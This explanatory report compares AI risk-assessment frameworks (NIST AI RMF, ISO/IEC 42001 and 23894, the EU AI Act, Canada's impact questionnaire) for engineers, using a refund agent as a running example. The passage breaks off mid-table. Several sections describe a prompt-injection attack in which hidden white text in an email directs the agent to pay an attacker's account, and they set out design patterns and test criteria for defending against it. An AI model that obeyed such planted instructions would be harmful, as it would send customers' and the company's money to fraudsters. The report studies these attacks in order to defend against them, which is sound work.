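# AI risk assessment frameworks compared, and where they fall short for engineers

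## What an AI risk assessment is and what an engineer needs from it

An AI risk assessment is a procedure for working out how an AI system could cause harm, how likely and how bad each harm would be, and what the people responsible for the system will do about it. Most organisations take the procedure from a framework, a published document or tool for finding, judging and treating the risks of AI systems. Governments, standards bodies and companies have issued many frameworks. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compares 16 selected after a search in November 2022, and more have appeared since.

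Managers, lawyers, auditors and engineers all use frameworks, but they need different things from them. An engineer has to decide which components the system has, what each may access and what separates them. These architectural decisions are hard to reverse. A manager may be content with a policy that the company will guard against manipulated inputs, but an engineer can't tell from that policy whether the program that opens customers' emails may also send customers money.

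### The usual steps

Most assessments follow the same steps, whatever the steps are called. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the general standard ISO 31000, lists them in order as scope and criteria, identification, analysis, evaluation, treatment and monitoring. ISO/IEC (2024) kept that sequence in standard 23894, its guidance on AI. Safety engineers have a similar document in ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), or Guide 51, written for people who draft product standards.

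Setting the scope means deciding which system to study, who will use it and for what. ISO/IEC include reasonably foreseeable misuse in the scope, meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that follows from predictable human behaviour. For a system that issues refunds, the scope should therefore include customers who lie.

The assessors then look for hazards. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a wrong address in a delivery database, and may exist for years without hurting anyone. For each hazard, they rate the likelihood and severity of the harm, usually on short ordered scales such as one to five. ISO/IEC break likelihood down into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. This breakdown is more useful to a designer than a single score because each part is a different place to intervene.

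Treatment means choosing controls. A control is a measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of a harm, whether technical (a permission limit) or organisational (a review). ISO defines the word more widely, as any measure that maintains or modifies risk, and notes that controls may not always have the effect people assume. ISO/IEC ranks inherently safe design as the best kind of control, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last, because a property of the design tends to keep working, while guards fail or people get round them, and users ignore instructions. Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act uses the same ranking, which the European Commission's *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024) sets out step by step.

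The risk that remains once the controls are in place is the residual risk. Somebody has to accept or reject it, and rejection means more controls or no release. Frameworks seldom fix the acceptable level. Under the draft European standard for the AI Act, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), providers must set objective criteria for what they will accept, but the draft contains no acceptable levels of its own. (It is still a draft. The German public enquiry listed in DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) closed on 11 November 2026.)

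After release, the organisation monitors the system and goes back to the earlier steps when something changes. It keeps its findings in a risk register, which lists the identified risks with their ratings, owners and controls.

### Two meanings of risk

Assessors who follow these steps can still reach opposite results, because the word "risk" has two standard definitions. ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be good or bad. ISO/IEC defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, where harm means injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. European lawmakers adopted the second definition, and the legal wording in the European Commission's *Article 3* matches it almost word for word.

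Take a retailer whose AI agent handles refund requests. An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. Suppose, with invented figures, that in one month the agent rejects 100 valid claims worth 60 euros each, mostly from customers who write the local language badly, and pays ten fraudulent claims of 200 euros each.

An assessor who starts from the company's objectives, where the main one is to keep refund spending within budget, will record the 2,000 euros of fraud as the main risk. The wrongful refusals left the company 6,000 euros better off, so the assessor may record them only as a possible lawsuit, or not at all. An assessor who starts from harm to people will rank the refusals first, since 100 customers lost money, perhaps because of where they come from, while the fraud hurt nobody outside the company. The company's own loss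 may count as damage to property under Guide 51, but in the CEN-CENELEC draft, damage to property matters only where it can affect someone's health, safety or fundamental rights.

A company using the first definition can still take the refusals into account, since it can adopt fair treatment as an objective and ISO's process includes consulting the people affected. But the definition doesn't require it to do so. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), calls the differences between managing risks to an organisation's objectives and addressing risks to individuals "fundamental". CEN-CENELEC exclude risk faced by organisations from the scope of their draft.

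An engineer cannot easily focus on one kind of failure and ignore the other, because the same component produces both. A stricter fraud check will probably turn away more honest customers. ISO/IEC warn that a measure against one risk can create another that is intolerable, and an assessment that counts only one of the two losses will miss this.

### The refund agent

The retailer's refund agent is the test case for each kind of framework. It reads customers' emails, looks up their orders in a database and pays refunds of up to 200 euros without approval. The design is ordinary. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives refund approval as an example of work that suits agents, and describes an agent as consisting of a model, the tools it can call, and its instructions.

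A mail program fetches each message from the support inbox and gives the model the text and the retailer's refund policy. The model finds the order number, uses a lookup tool to get the order record, and compares the claim with the policy. If the claim appears to meet the policy and is for 200 euros or less, the model calls the payment tool with an order number, an amount and a destination account. Larger claims wait in a queue for a member of staff. Finally, the model writes a reply to the customer, and the system adds an entry to its log.

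This first version sends everything through one model, and the text of a stranger's email goes into the same prompt as the company's instructions. The engineers have six decisions to make before it is finished.

1. What may each tool do? The payment tool can take any amount and any account. Or it can take only an order number and return the money to the card that paid. OpenAI suggest rating every tool by whether it can write as well as read, whether its effects are reversible, which permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. On those criteria the payment tool comes out high and a read-only lookup fairly low, unless the lookup can open other customers' orders.
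2. Can the text of an email influence the payment step? In the version above it can, completely.
3. When must a person approve? In OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* the mechanism is simple: the model asks for an action and the run pauses until someone approves or rejects it. Where to put the pause is harder. A limit of 200 euros per payment does nothing about six payments of 190 euros, and Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, point out that tired or overloaded reviewers wave unsafe actions through.
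4. What goes into the log? A list of payments will satisfy the accounts department. To find out why the agent made a payment, someone will need the email, the arguments of each tool call, the version of the policy and the name of any approver. That log is then a store of personal data in its own right.
5. How does the company undo an action? It may never recover a transfer to a stranger's account. If the system holds each payment for a day before release, staff can cancel it, and honest customers wait a day longer.
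6. What can the system reach on the network? It needs the mail server, the order database and the payment provider. With open internet access, a manipulated agent could also send customer data anywhere.

Some of these decisions are easy to change. The 200-euro limit, for example, is a number in a settings file. The second decision is harder to change because it determines how many models the system has and what passes between them, and most of the code depends on that structure.

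### From a demand to a test

A framework helps with such decisions to the extent that it offers traceability, which means engineers can follow each of its demands to a risk in their system, then to the component where the risk arises, to a control, and to a test with a pass criterion. Where a link is missing, engineers fill it in with their own judgement, so two teams working from the same document may build very different things. Xia and colleagues ask for a similar property, which they call "connectedness".

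One complete chain for the refund agent starts with prompt injection, an attack in which text a model reads, such as an email, contains instructions that the model then follows.

The demand can come from Article 9 of the AI Act, which requires providers to eliminate or reduce identified risks, as far as technically feasible, through the design and development of the system. The refund agent probably isn't covered, because this duty applies to high-risk systems, and *Risk levels*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, puts customer service chatbots among the applications with no or minimal rules. Still, the wording of Article 9 is typical of such demands, and it includes nothing specific about emails or payments.

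One risk is that a fraudster places a small genuine order and then emails a complaint, with a line of white text on a white background below it. The line states that the retailer has verified this customer and that the agent must pay 200 euros to a certain account. The hazard is that a model able to move money reads text written by a stranger. Benchmarks give a first idea of the likelihood. *INFUSE* (2026), which covers attacks planted in material that agents read, reports an average success rate of 19.6% when a language model judged the attempts and 15.4% under a rule-based check. At the higher rate, fifty attempts a month would produce about ten successes, or the 2,000 euros of fraud assumed earlier. This estimate is little more than a placeholder, because the agents in that benchmark had no defences and did other tasks, and the retailer doesn't know how many fraudsters will try.

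The component to change is the connection between the step that reads the email and the payment tool, rather than the model. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises against waiting for a model that never falls for the trick. According to its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the attack will remain a residual risk that no product can fully remove, and developers have to manage it through design, build and operation.

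The control follows from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger any consequential action. Their six design patterns all apply this principle, to varying degrees. In one, the agent fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted. That would not protect the retailer, because the list would still be "look up the order, pay the refund", and the hidden line could change the amount and the account. A stronger pattern uses a quarantined model, which reads the untrusted text but has no tools, and a privileged model, which has tools but never sees the text.

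In the refund agent, the quarantined model would read the email and return two fields, an order number and a reason from a fixed list. Ordinary code would reject any output that doesn't fit this format. Otherwise, it would look up the order and refund the amount in the order record to the original means of payment. These rules are so simple that the privileged side would hardly need a model. The fraudster's email would fail because the output has no field for an account or an amount.

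The hidden line could still make the quarantined model report "arrived damaged" for an intact parcel, but so could a plain lie in the visible part of the email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make the same observation about an agent that sorts invoices, where an attacker who can fool the reading model gains no more than by submitting a fake invoice. If the quarantined model drafts the reply to the customer, an attacker controls part of what the company sends out, so fixed templates are safer. The system is also less useful with these restrictions, since a customer with three orders and a complicated story will end up in the queue for staff.

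A filter that scans emails for suspicious instructions would be a cheaper control, and OpenAI recommends several such layers alongside access controls. The filter counts as a guard in the ISO/IEC ranking, one step below a design change. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that filters make attacks harder but offer no guarantees.

Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", and the metric needs to be chosen carefully. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 21.7% when the scorer counted every use of the attacker's target tool as a success. When the scorer also checked what the agent had passed to the tool, the rate on the same runs was 1.2%. Another defect discarded 91% of the attack texts before the agent saw them but still counted each one as a trial. The first error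 would badly distort the refund agent's results, because most honest emails also lead to a call to the payment tool. The second would give a system a perfect score even if no attack had reached it.

A usable criterion might require testers to send 300 emails with injected instructions to a copy of the system that has a dummy payment service. The system passes if it makes no payment whose order, amount or destination differs from what the order record requires, if the log shows that every injected text reached the quarantined model, and if the agent still settles at least 95% of a set of honest claims correctly. Testers judge the result by the payments made and the record of tool calls. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) describes a similar approach in AgentDojo, a public test environment with a banking suite. If 1% of attacks succeeded, the chance of all 300 failing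 would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. If all 300 fail, testers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1% for attacks like the ones in the test, though real fraudsters will try others.

Someone at the retailer then decides whether to accept the residual risk. An NCSC author quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* says that a system that cannot tolerate this risk may not be a good use for a language model.

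This chain settles the first two of the six decisions and part of the fourth. It helps little with approval, undoing a payment or network access, which need separate chains.

### Kinds of framework

The following sections compare frameworks by which links in this chain each kind supplies and which it leaves to the engineers. This comparison is deliberately narrow. A framework can help a board decide whether to build a system, make a named person answerable for it, or give the people it affects a hearing, and do so well without mentioning any of the system's components. General documents are also limited in what they can prescribe. The JRC accepts that standards need not specify treatments for every AI system, but it expects explicit requirements on processes and outcomes, and proof by testing that the controls work.

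This report distinguishes five kinds of framework. Management-system standards and related frameworks, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards institute NIST, cover how an organisation runs its processes. Impact assessments are structured studies, often questionnaires, of how a system may affect people and society; Canada's government has one for algorithms. Legal duties apply to the parties named in the law. Engineering methods examine a particular design to work out how it could lead to harm (hazard analysis) or what an attacker could do to it (threat modelling). Catalogues pair known risks with known controls, and the design patterns above are a small example.

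| Kind | Example | Subject | What its users have at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management standard | ISO 31000, NIST's framework | The organisation's processes | Policies, assigned roles, a risk register |
| Impact assessment | Canada's questionnaire | Effects on people and society | Documented answers, sometimes a score |
| Legal duty | Article 9 of the AI Act | Systems in a legal category | Evidence of compliance |
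| Engineering method | Hazard analysis, threat modelling | One particular design | Paths to harm, and requirements that block them |
| Risk-to-control catalogue | Patterns of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Risks that recur across systems | Candidate controls |

The categories overlap. The CEN-CENELEC draft exists to support a legal duty, but its table of contents looks more like that of an engineering method, with sections running from hazards and risk scenarios through test plans to the verification of controls.

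## General risk-management standards

A retailer looking for a recognised way to assess its refund agent will probably start with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or with ISO. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. ISO 31000 covers risk in general, ISO/IEC 23894 covers AI risk, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI. ISO wrote the last two jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC 42001 is the only one of these four documents that a company can be certified against. All four are for organisations of any size in any sector.

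### The NIST framework

The US Congress ordered NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) in 2020, and NIST drafted it using three workshops and public comments on two drafts. The framework defines risk as a composite of how probable an event is and how large its consequences are. The consequences can be good or bad, as in ISO's definition, but NIST explicitly counts harm to individuals, communities and society as well as to organisations. The retailer's assessors should therefore record both the wrongful refusals and the fraud, though NIST leaves them to decide which matters more.

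Teams work mainly from the Core, which NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides into four functions. Each function has categories, and each category has subcategories. Most subcategories are single sentences describing an outcome the organisation should reach.

| Function | Categories | Subcategories | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 6 | 19 | Policies, roles, training, suppliers |
| Map | 5 | 18 | Purpose, context, components, likely impacts |
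| Measure | 4 | 22 | Tests, metrics, monitoring |
| Manage | 4 | 13 | Priorities, responses, shutdown, incidents |
| Total | 19 | 72 | |

Govern applies to the whole organisation, while a team can apply the other functions to a single system. NIST expects most users to set up Govern first, then move to Map, and then to Measure or Manage, although any order is allowed. By the end of Map, the team should know enough to decide whether to build the system.

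NIST's subcategory Map 1.5 reads "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." The retailer might write that it accepts up to 500 euros of fraud a month and the wrongful refusal of at most one valid claim in 200 (both figures are invented). Engineers could use those numbers for Measure 2.6, which requires a demonstration that the residual risk stays within the tolerance. Together the two subcategories outline a pass criterion, but NIST supplies no numbers and no way to derive them. A retailer that wrote only "we have a low tolerance for fraud" would also have documented a tolerance.

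Under Measure 2.7, the team evaluates "AI system security and resilience" and documents the result. The subcategory does not specify an attack, sample size or threshold. The test with 300 injected emails in the previous section would satisfy it, but a two-page memo from a consultant who spent an afternoon with the system probably would too.

Manage 2.4 is closer to something an engineer can build. It calls for mechanisms, and people responsible for them, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate AI systems" that behave in ways inconsistent with their intended use. The refund agent needs an off switch and someone with the authority to use it. The engineers still have to choose what the switch turns off. Revoking the payment tool's credentials stops further payments but lets the agent keep answering customers, while shutting down the whole agent stops both. Neither option recovers payments already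 sent.

Few of the 72 outcomes in the NIST AI Risk Management Framework call for something like an off switch. Thirty-seven call for documentation, including 15 of the 18 in the Map function. This paperwork has some value, because a team has to find out what its components are before it can list them. But a reviewer could check most of Map by reading files, without running the agent.

The framework also covers things engineers tend to forget. Measure 3.3 calls for a way for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal outcomes. None of the six decisions in the previous section includes a way for customers to appeal a wrongly rejected claim; the fifth is about recovering the company's money. A team working through the Measure function would notice the gap. Appeals would also give the team a supply of confirmed errors, and NIST wants such feedback included in the system's metrics.

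NIST publishes a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework, called the Playbook, which suggests practical actions for achieving the framework's outcomes. Both are voluntary. Users choose the suggestions that suit them and can submit their own, and NIST planned to review comments twice a year.

Profiles, the other way to make the framework more specific, apply its functions to a sector, a technology or one organisation's situation. A company can also write a current profile of how it manages AI risk and a target profile of how it wants to manage it, then plan how to close the gap. The retailer's current profile might record that staff check only single payments above 200 euros, and its target profile might add a check on each customer's daily total. NIST does not prescribe a template for profiles.

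NIST published its profile for generative AI in July 2024. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile* lists the profile's twelve risks, which include information security, harmful bias and confabulation (confident false statements). For the refund agent, prompt injection belongs under information security, refusing customers who write badly under harmful bias, and inventing a refund rule under confabulation. The list is a better starting point for finding risks than the Core, though several entries, such as information about chemical and nuclear weapons, hardly concern a retailer.

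### Why NIST left the design open

NIST says it made its framework voluntary and independent of sector and use to give organisations "of all sizes and in all sectors" the flexibility to use it. According to an appendix, NIST intended from the start that the framework would offer a catalogue of outcomes instead of "one-size-fits-all requirements", suit any AI technology and work under any legal regime. It was also meant to be understandable to senior executives and technical enough for practitioners. In the Core, NIST adds that the actions "do not constitute a checklist" and that an organisation may select only some of the categories.

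NIST argues that the acceptable level of risk depends on the application, the law, the norms of the sector and the organisation's resources. A large retailer can absorb a wrong payment of 200 euros, but the error rate it tolerates would be unacceptable in a system that sets drug doses. NIST also saw no consensus on robust ways to measure AI risk, and warned that people can oversimplify or game the metrics. The scoring error in the previous section, which greatly inflated a measured attack success rate, suggests that this caution was reasonable, because a number fixed in 2023 might have locked in a bad measure for years.

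These are good reasons for not setting thresholds, but they explain less well why the framework covers so little about system structure. A system's design determines whether a stranger's text can reach a tool that moves money, whatever the company's appetite for risk. NIST could have required teams to list every path from outside text to a tool that acts, a requirement that would apply to agents in any sector and involve no numbers. However, the framework also had to fit classifiers and recommenders, which often have no such tools, and NIST finished it before companies widely used agents. Researchers disagree about whether this generality is a fault, a debate that belongs with the studies comparing framework texts.

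NIST concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be ready to use where people can't settle what level of risk is tolerable. *Standardizing AI Risk Assessments for Critical Infrastructure*, published by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), similarly says from an industrial perspective that good frameworks exist, but turning them into consistent practice "is harder than it looks". The reasons it gives include the lack of a shared taxonomy of AI failures and how little AI specialists and plant engineers know of each other's methods.

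### Scoring an organisation against the framework

NIST's AI framework includes no way for a company to measure its progress. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) proposes a maturity model, a scale for rating that progress, to fill this gap. NIST has such models for cybersecurity and privacy, but none for AI.

The model is a questionnaire of 60 statements, grouped into nine topics, that together cover every subcategory. Each statement describes a verifiable action, such as "We regularly evaluate and document security issues related to our AI systems". Evaluators use only the statements that fit the system's current stage, from planning to deployment. They can score each of these statements or, for the coarser assessment some practitioners wanted, only the nine topics.

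Dotan and colleagues cite earlier research on large companies in 2022, in which 76% made AI ethics commitments, employed people to work on AI ethics or took part in public debate about it. Only 9% reported documenting their data and models, and 2% kept a log of incidents. Dotan and colleagues warn that patchy adoption of a framework can become a "misleading veneer" over harmful practices.

Dotan and colleagues' own questionnaire could contribute to the same problem. The retailer might review security every quarter and score well on the security statement while leaving the first version of the agent unchanged, because the statement covers whether reviews happen, not their findings. They tried out the model on a convenience sample of startup leaders, investors and ethics experts, some from the NIST team, and left case studies for later. They offer no evidence yet that organisations with higher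 scores run safer systems.

### ISO 31000 and its version for AI

At every step of the ISO 31000 process described in the previous section, the organisation consults the people with a stake in the result, and records and reports what it finds. The standard also includes principles and advice on how leaders can build risk management into the organisation. All of it is guidance, so companies can't get a certificate for following it.

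Suppose the retailer sets the scope as one year of refunds. It decides to rate likelihood and severity from one to five, multiply the two ratings and treat any risk that scores above six. ISO prescribes no such formula, but many organisations use one. The assessors identify prompt injection and rate it four for likelihood and two for severity, since each loss is at most 200 euros. The score is eight, so they must choose a treatment. If the retailer had set the threshold at ten, the first version of the agent could have gone ahead unchanged with the same ratings. ISO asks the company to choose its criteria with care, but an engineer could not work out from the process which threshold was right.

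ISO/IEC 23894 adds AI-specific guidance to this process. Its annexes list possible objectives for an organisation's AI, such as fairness and security, and common sources of risk, such as a high level of automation. They also relate the process to the stages of an AI system's life cycle. The entry on automation could prompt the retailer's team to note that the agent pays up to 200 euros without human oversight. The guidance is most useful when a team is looking for risks, but it leaves the team to choose the controls and tests.

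### From guidance to a certificate

ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) is a management-system standard. It has the same clause structure as ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, so companies that already hold those certificates can add it to their existing system. According to its introduction, it "avoids specific guidance on management processes". ISO/IEC expect organisations to use other frameworks for the details, and ISO/IEC 23894 and the AI RMF are two options.

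Clause 6.1.2 of ISO 42001 requires a consistent process for assessing AI risks. According to *ISO 42001 Requirements*, a summary by Advisera, which sells compliance products, the process must establish what could go wrong, how serious and how likely it is, and which risks need action. The organisation must keep records of the results. Speeki, another vendor, adds that the standard mandates no method and that the organisation bases the criteria on its own appetite for risk. The retailer's multiplication would therefore meet the requirement with a threshold of either six or ten.

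Clause 6.1.3 of ISO 42001 covers risk treatment. The organisation must "determine all controls that are necessary" for the treatments it has chosen, as quoted in Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained*. It must also compare these controls with the list in Annex A and add any necessary control it has missed. Management approves how the organisation will handle the significant risks, and the Statement of Applicability records which controls apply and why.

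Clause 6.1.4 adds an impact assessment. According to the compliance vendor ISMS.online, the risk assessment in clause 6.1.2 covers effects on the organisation itself, while the impact assessment covers effects on individuals, groups and society. The standard therefore includes both meanings of risk from the previous section. ISO/IEC 42005 gives separate guidance on impact assessments. The retailer's fraud losses would appear in the risk assessment and its wrongful refusals in the impact assessment. A stricter fraud check affects both, so someone has to read the two assessments together.

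Clauses 8.2, 8.3 and 8.4, under "Operation", repeat the titles of these three clauses. The organisation designs its assessments and treatments under clause 6 and carries them out under clause 8, repeating the assessments at planned intervals and after significant changes. Replacing the refund agent's model should lead to a new assessment, and so should raising its payment limit from 200 to 2,000 euros, even if that change is easy to make. Later clauses add internal audits, management reviews and corrective action.

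Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls in nine groups over four pages, and Annex B gives 25 pages of guidance on implementing them. The groups cover policies, roles, resources, impact assessment, the system's life cycle, data, information for interested parties, use, and relations with suppliers and customers. Some titles are close to engineering, such as "AI system verification and validation". None of the titles mentions what a tool may do, how to separate components or how to reverse an action. ISO/IEC 27001 covers access control, so a retailer that uses both standards has more guidance than one that uses only ISO/IEC 42001.

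According to ANSI, certification bodies check organisations against the requirements, and accreditation bodies check the certifiers. A certificate is evidence that the organisation has a documented process, uses it and corrects it. The assessment firm Schellman expects an organisation with a certified system to have documented and carried out its process for measuring AI risks. After an incident, an investigator at a certified company should be able to find out who accepted which risk, and when. Such a record is useful, and many companies could not produce one.

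The certificate does not mean that any particular system is safe. Two retailers could both record prompt injection as a risk and treat it differently. One might separate the model that reads emails from the payment tool. The other might keep a single model with access to both, buy an email filter, train its staff and have a director accept the residual risk. Both could pass the audit because both followed their own procedures. A good auditor would question a risk register that omitted prompt injection, but the standard contains no design to compare the agent with. Organisations also set the scope of their management system under clause 4.3, so a business partner should check whether it covers the refund agent.

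In March 2026, European standards bodies approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard without changes. National bodies had until September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

### How closely the two families match

NIST has published a crosswalk between the AI RMF and the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. The crosswalk pairs each of the AI RMF's 72 subcategories with at least one ISO/IEC clause or control, and it includes all 38 of the ISO/IEC controls. This suggests that the two documents cover the same topics.

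The pairs are matches between a NIST sentence and the titles of ISO/IEC items, however, with no explanation and no rating of how close each match is. Some are obviously close. Govern 2.2, which deals with training, goes with clause 7.2, "Competence". Others are loose. NIST pairs Measure 2.7, on security, with seven controls:

- data for development
- roles and responsibilities
- alignment with other policies
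- the impact assessment process
- objectives for responsible development
- documentation of the design
- objectives for responsible use

This list omits the control on verification and validation, although NIST pairs that control with the subcategories on reliability and safety. A team that relied on the crosswalk could match every security item without testing how the agent handles a hostile email.

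The off switch in Manage 2.4 is also poorly matched. Its four counterparts cover intended use, information for users, technical documentation and processes for responsible design. A retailer could satisfy all four and still have no way to stop payments. Technical documentation is a counterpart to 11 of the 72 subcategories, which suggests that the families overlap most on documentation.

The crosswalk also contains small errors, such as a row that gives the control on roles and responsibilities the title "Management review inputs", which belongs to a different clause. A compliance officer can still use the crosswalk as an index to avoid filing the same policy twice, but it can't show that a system that meets a NIST outcome also meets the ISO/IEC control beside it.

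### The refund agent under both

Map 4.2 is the NIST subcategory that comes nearest to architecture. It requires that "internal risk controls for components of the AI system", including third-party AI, be "identified and documented". The retailer's team could write:

| Component | Control |
|---|---|
| Mail program | Spam filter |
| Model (from an outside supplier) | Supplier's safeguards, written instructions |
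| Order lookup tool | Read-only access |
| Payment tool | Limit of 200 euros per payment |
| Log | Access for named staff only |

This list is accurate, and it meets Map 4.2. It also describes the first version of the agent, from which an attacker can steal money with a line of white text in an email. The team examined each component separately, but the danger lies in the connection between the model and the payment tool. The exercise does make the team look at the payment tool, and they may well ask what it should be able to do, whether someone should approve its payments and whether a delay would let staff cancel them.

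Control A.6.2.8, on recording event logs, is the control in ISO/IEC 42001 most likely to settle an engineering decision outright. If the retailer adopts it, the agent will have a log. But an entry such as "14:02, order 8841, 190 euros refunded" records an event without showing which email caused the payment. The engineers still have to decide what each entry contains and how long to keep it.

| Decision | NIST, Map 4.2 | ISO/IEC 42001, A.6.2.8 |
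|---|---|---|
| 1. What each tool may do | Raises | Leaves out |
| 2. Whether email text can influence payments | Leaves out | Leaves out |
| 3. When a person must approve | Raises | Leaves out |
| 4. What goes into the log | Leaves out | Settles that a log exists, raises its contents |
| 5. How to undo an action | Raises | Leaves out |
| 6. What the system can reach on the network | Leaves out | Leaves out |

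Other readers might fill in some cells differently. For example, a team that counts the network connection as a component would find that Map 4.2 raises the sixth decision.

One item from each document is also a small sample. Elsewhere in the Core, Map 3.5 calls for human oversight processes, Manage 4.1 for plans that include override and recovery, and Measure 2.4 for monitoring of the system and its components in production. The security evaluation under Measure 2.7 could bring up email text and network access if the evaluators know about prompt injection. A diligent team would probably find all six decisions in the 72 subcategories, but it would have to make each one from its own knowledge. A team without security experience might not realise that it has to make the second decision. A simulated use of the AI RMF, discussed with the controlled tests, gives some evidence of how people cope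 with this.

### Revisions and profiles for agents

NIST's main page on the AI RMF, *AI Risk Management Framework*, states that version 1.0 "is being revised", well ahead of the formal review NIST had promised by 2028. The known instructions for the revision have little to do with engineering. According to a notice added later to the web edition of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

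That would affect Govern 3, which covers diversity and inclusion in the workforce and in decisions about risk, and Map 1.2, which calls for demographic diversity among the people who study a system's context. The retailer should also watch Measure 2.11, on fairness and bias, where a team would most likely discover that the agent turns away customers who write the local language badly. The published instruction does not make clear whether NIST will change that subcategory.

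The 2023 text of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is still the one in use. In *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, Saxton (2026) mapped a set of company controls to the framework and checked the mapping on 10 November 2026, when it still had 72 items. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, reports that an executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" and "AI" with "SI", but leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), modified the day after the order, has the new heading but still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name. Engineers may need to use both terms when searching for newer NIST documents.

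NIST is working on more profiles. In April 2026 it released a concept note for one on critical infrastructure, such as power grids, but this is an early outline and not yet usable guidance. KPMG's *NIST Draft Cybersecurity Framework for AI* (2026) describes a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which extends NIST's separate Cybersecurity Framework to AI. NIST intends companies to use it with the AI RMF. NIST also has an initiative on standards for AI agents, but the AI RMF page lists no profile for them. NIST's control overlays, which adapt security controls to AI systems, are closer to what an engineer needs.

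The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, produced the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025). In February 2026, Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and four co-authors followed it with the 67-page *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), they argue that approaches centred on the model cannot deal adequately with agents, which make decisions independently and can pursue their own sub-goals.

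Whether an assessment covers single outputs or a whole series of actions matters when, for example, a fraudster obtains several refunds just under the retailer's limit. Each of the model's outputs may look reasonable, and only a check on the whole series would catch the fraud. The Berkeley profile is voluntary, like the framework it extends, and comes from a university centre, so a retailer that wants this kind of guidance has to look for it.

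## Impact assessments and the duties of the EU AI Act

A company that follows ISO 31000 or the NIST framework sets its own thresholds. Canada's federal government sets them for its departments. Officials fill in a questionnaire, and the resulting score determines which safeguards the system needs. The EU's AI Act has no score, but it legally requires risk management for high-risk systems. Canada and the EU both give priority to harm to people outside the organisation, so the 100 customers the refund agent wrongly refuses count for more than its losses to fraud.

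### How Canada scores a system

The *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. It comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets administrative rules for the federal government. Departments must complete it for any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that could affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. The directive applies to about 97 institutions, with a few exceptions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

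A retailer isn't one of them, but the licence for the online version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* allows use outside government. The retailer can therefore assess its agent as if it were a federal system.

A team completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase. The answers earn points in eight areas.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
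| Project (reasons, public scrutiny, legal authority) | 10 | 22 |
| System (capabilities, developer, accountability) | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm (type, explainability, learning in use) | 9 | 15 |
| Decision (field, such as health or benefits) | 1 | 8 |
| Impact (rights, health, money, reversibility) | 20 | 52 |
| Data (personal information, sources, bias) | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
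| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking (data quality, fair procedure, privacy) | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

The system and algorithm areas supply 32 of the 169 risk points, or 19%. In an earlier version from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, they supplied 6 of 126, and the only question about the system carried no points. Much of this change probably came with the June 2025 update. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, that update added more detailed questions about systems, algorithms and impacts. The data and impact areas still account for almost two thirds of the raw score.

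If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum of 77 points, the team deducts 15% of the raw score. The threshold is 61.6 points, so a project with 62 mitigation points gets the whole deduction and a project with 61 gets none. The Secretariat's page of 28 May 2026 confirms that this rule still applies.

A system with a raw score of 52% of the maximum, or about 88 points, stays at 52% if it has 61 mitigation points, which puts it at Level III on the four-level scale. With 62 mitigation points, its score drops to 0.85 × 52 = 44.2%, which is Level II. The deduction changes the level only for scores just above a boundary. A system at 65% drops to about 55% and remains at Level III, and the deduction can bring a Level III system down to Level II only if its raw score is no higher than about 58%.

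### What each level requires

The duties for each level are in an appendix to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. These were the main ones in the text of April 2023:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
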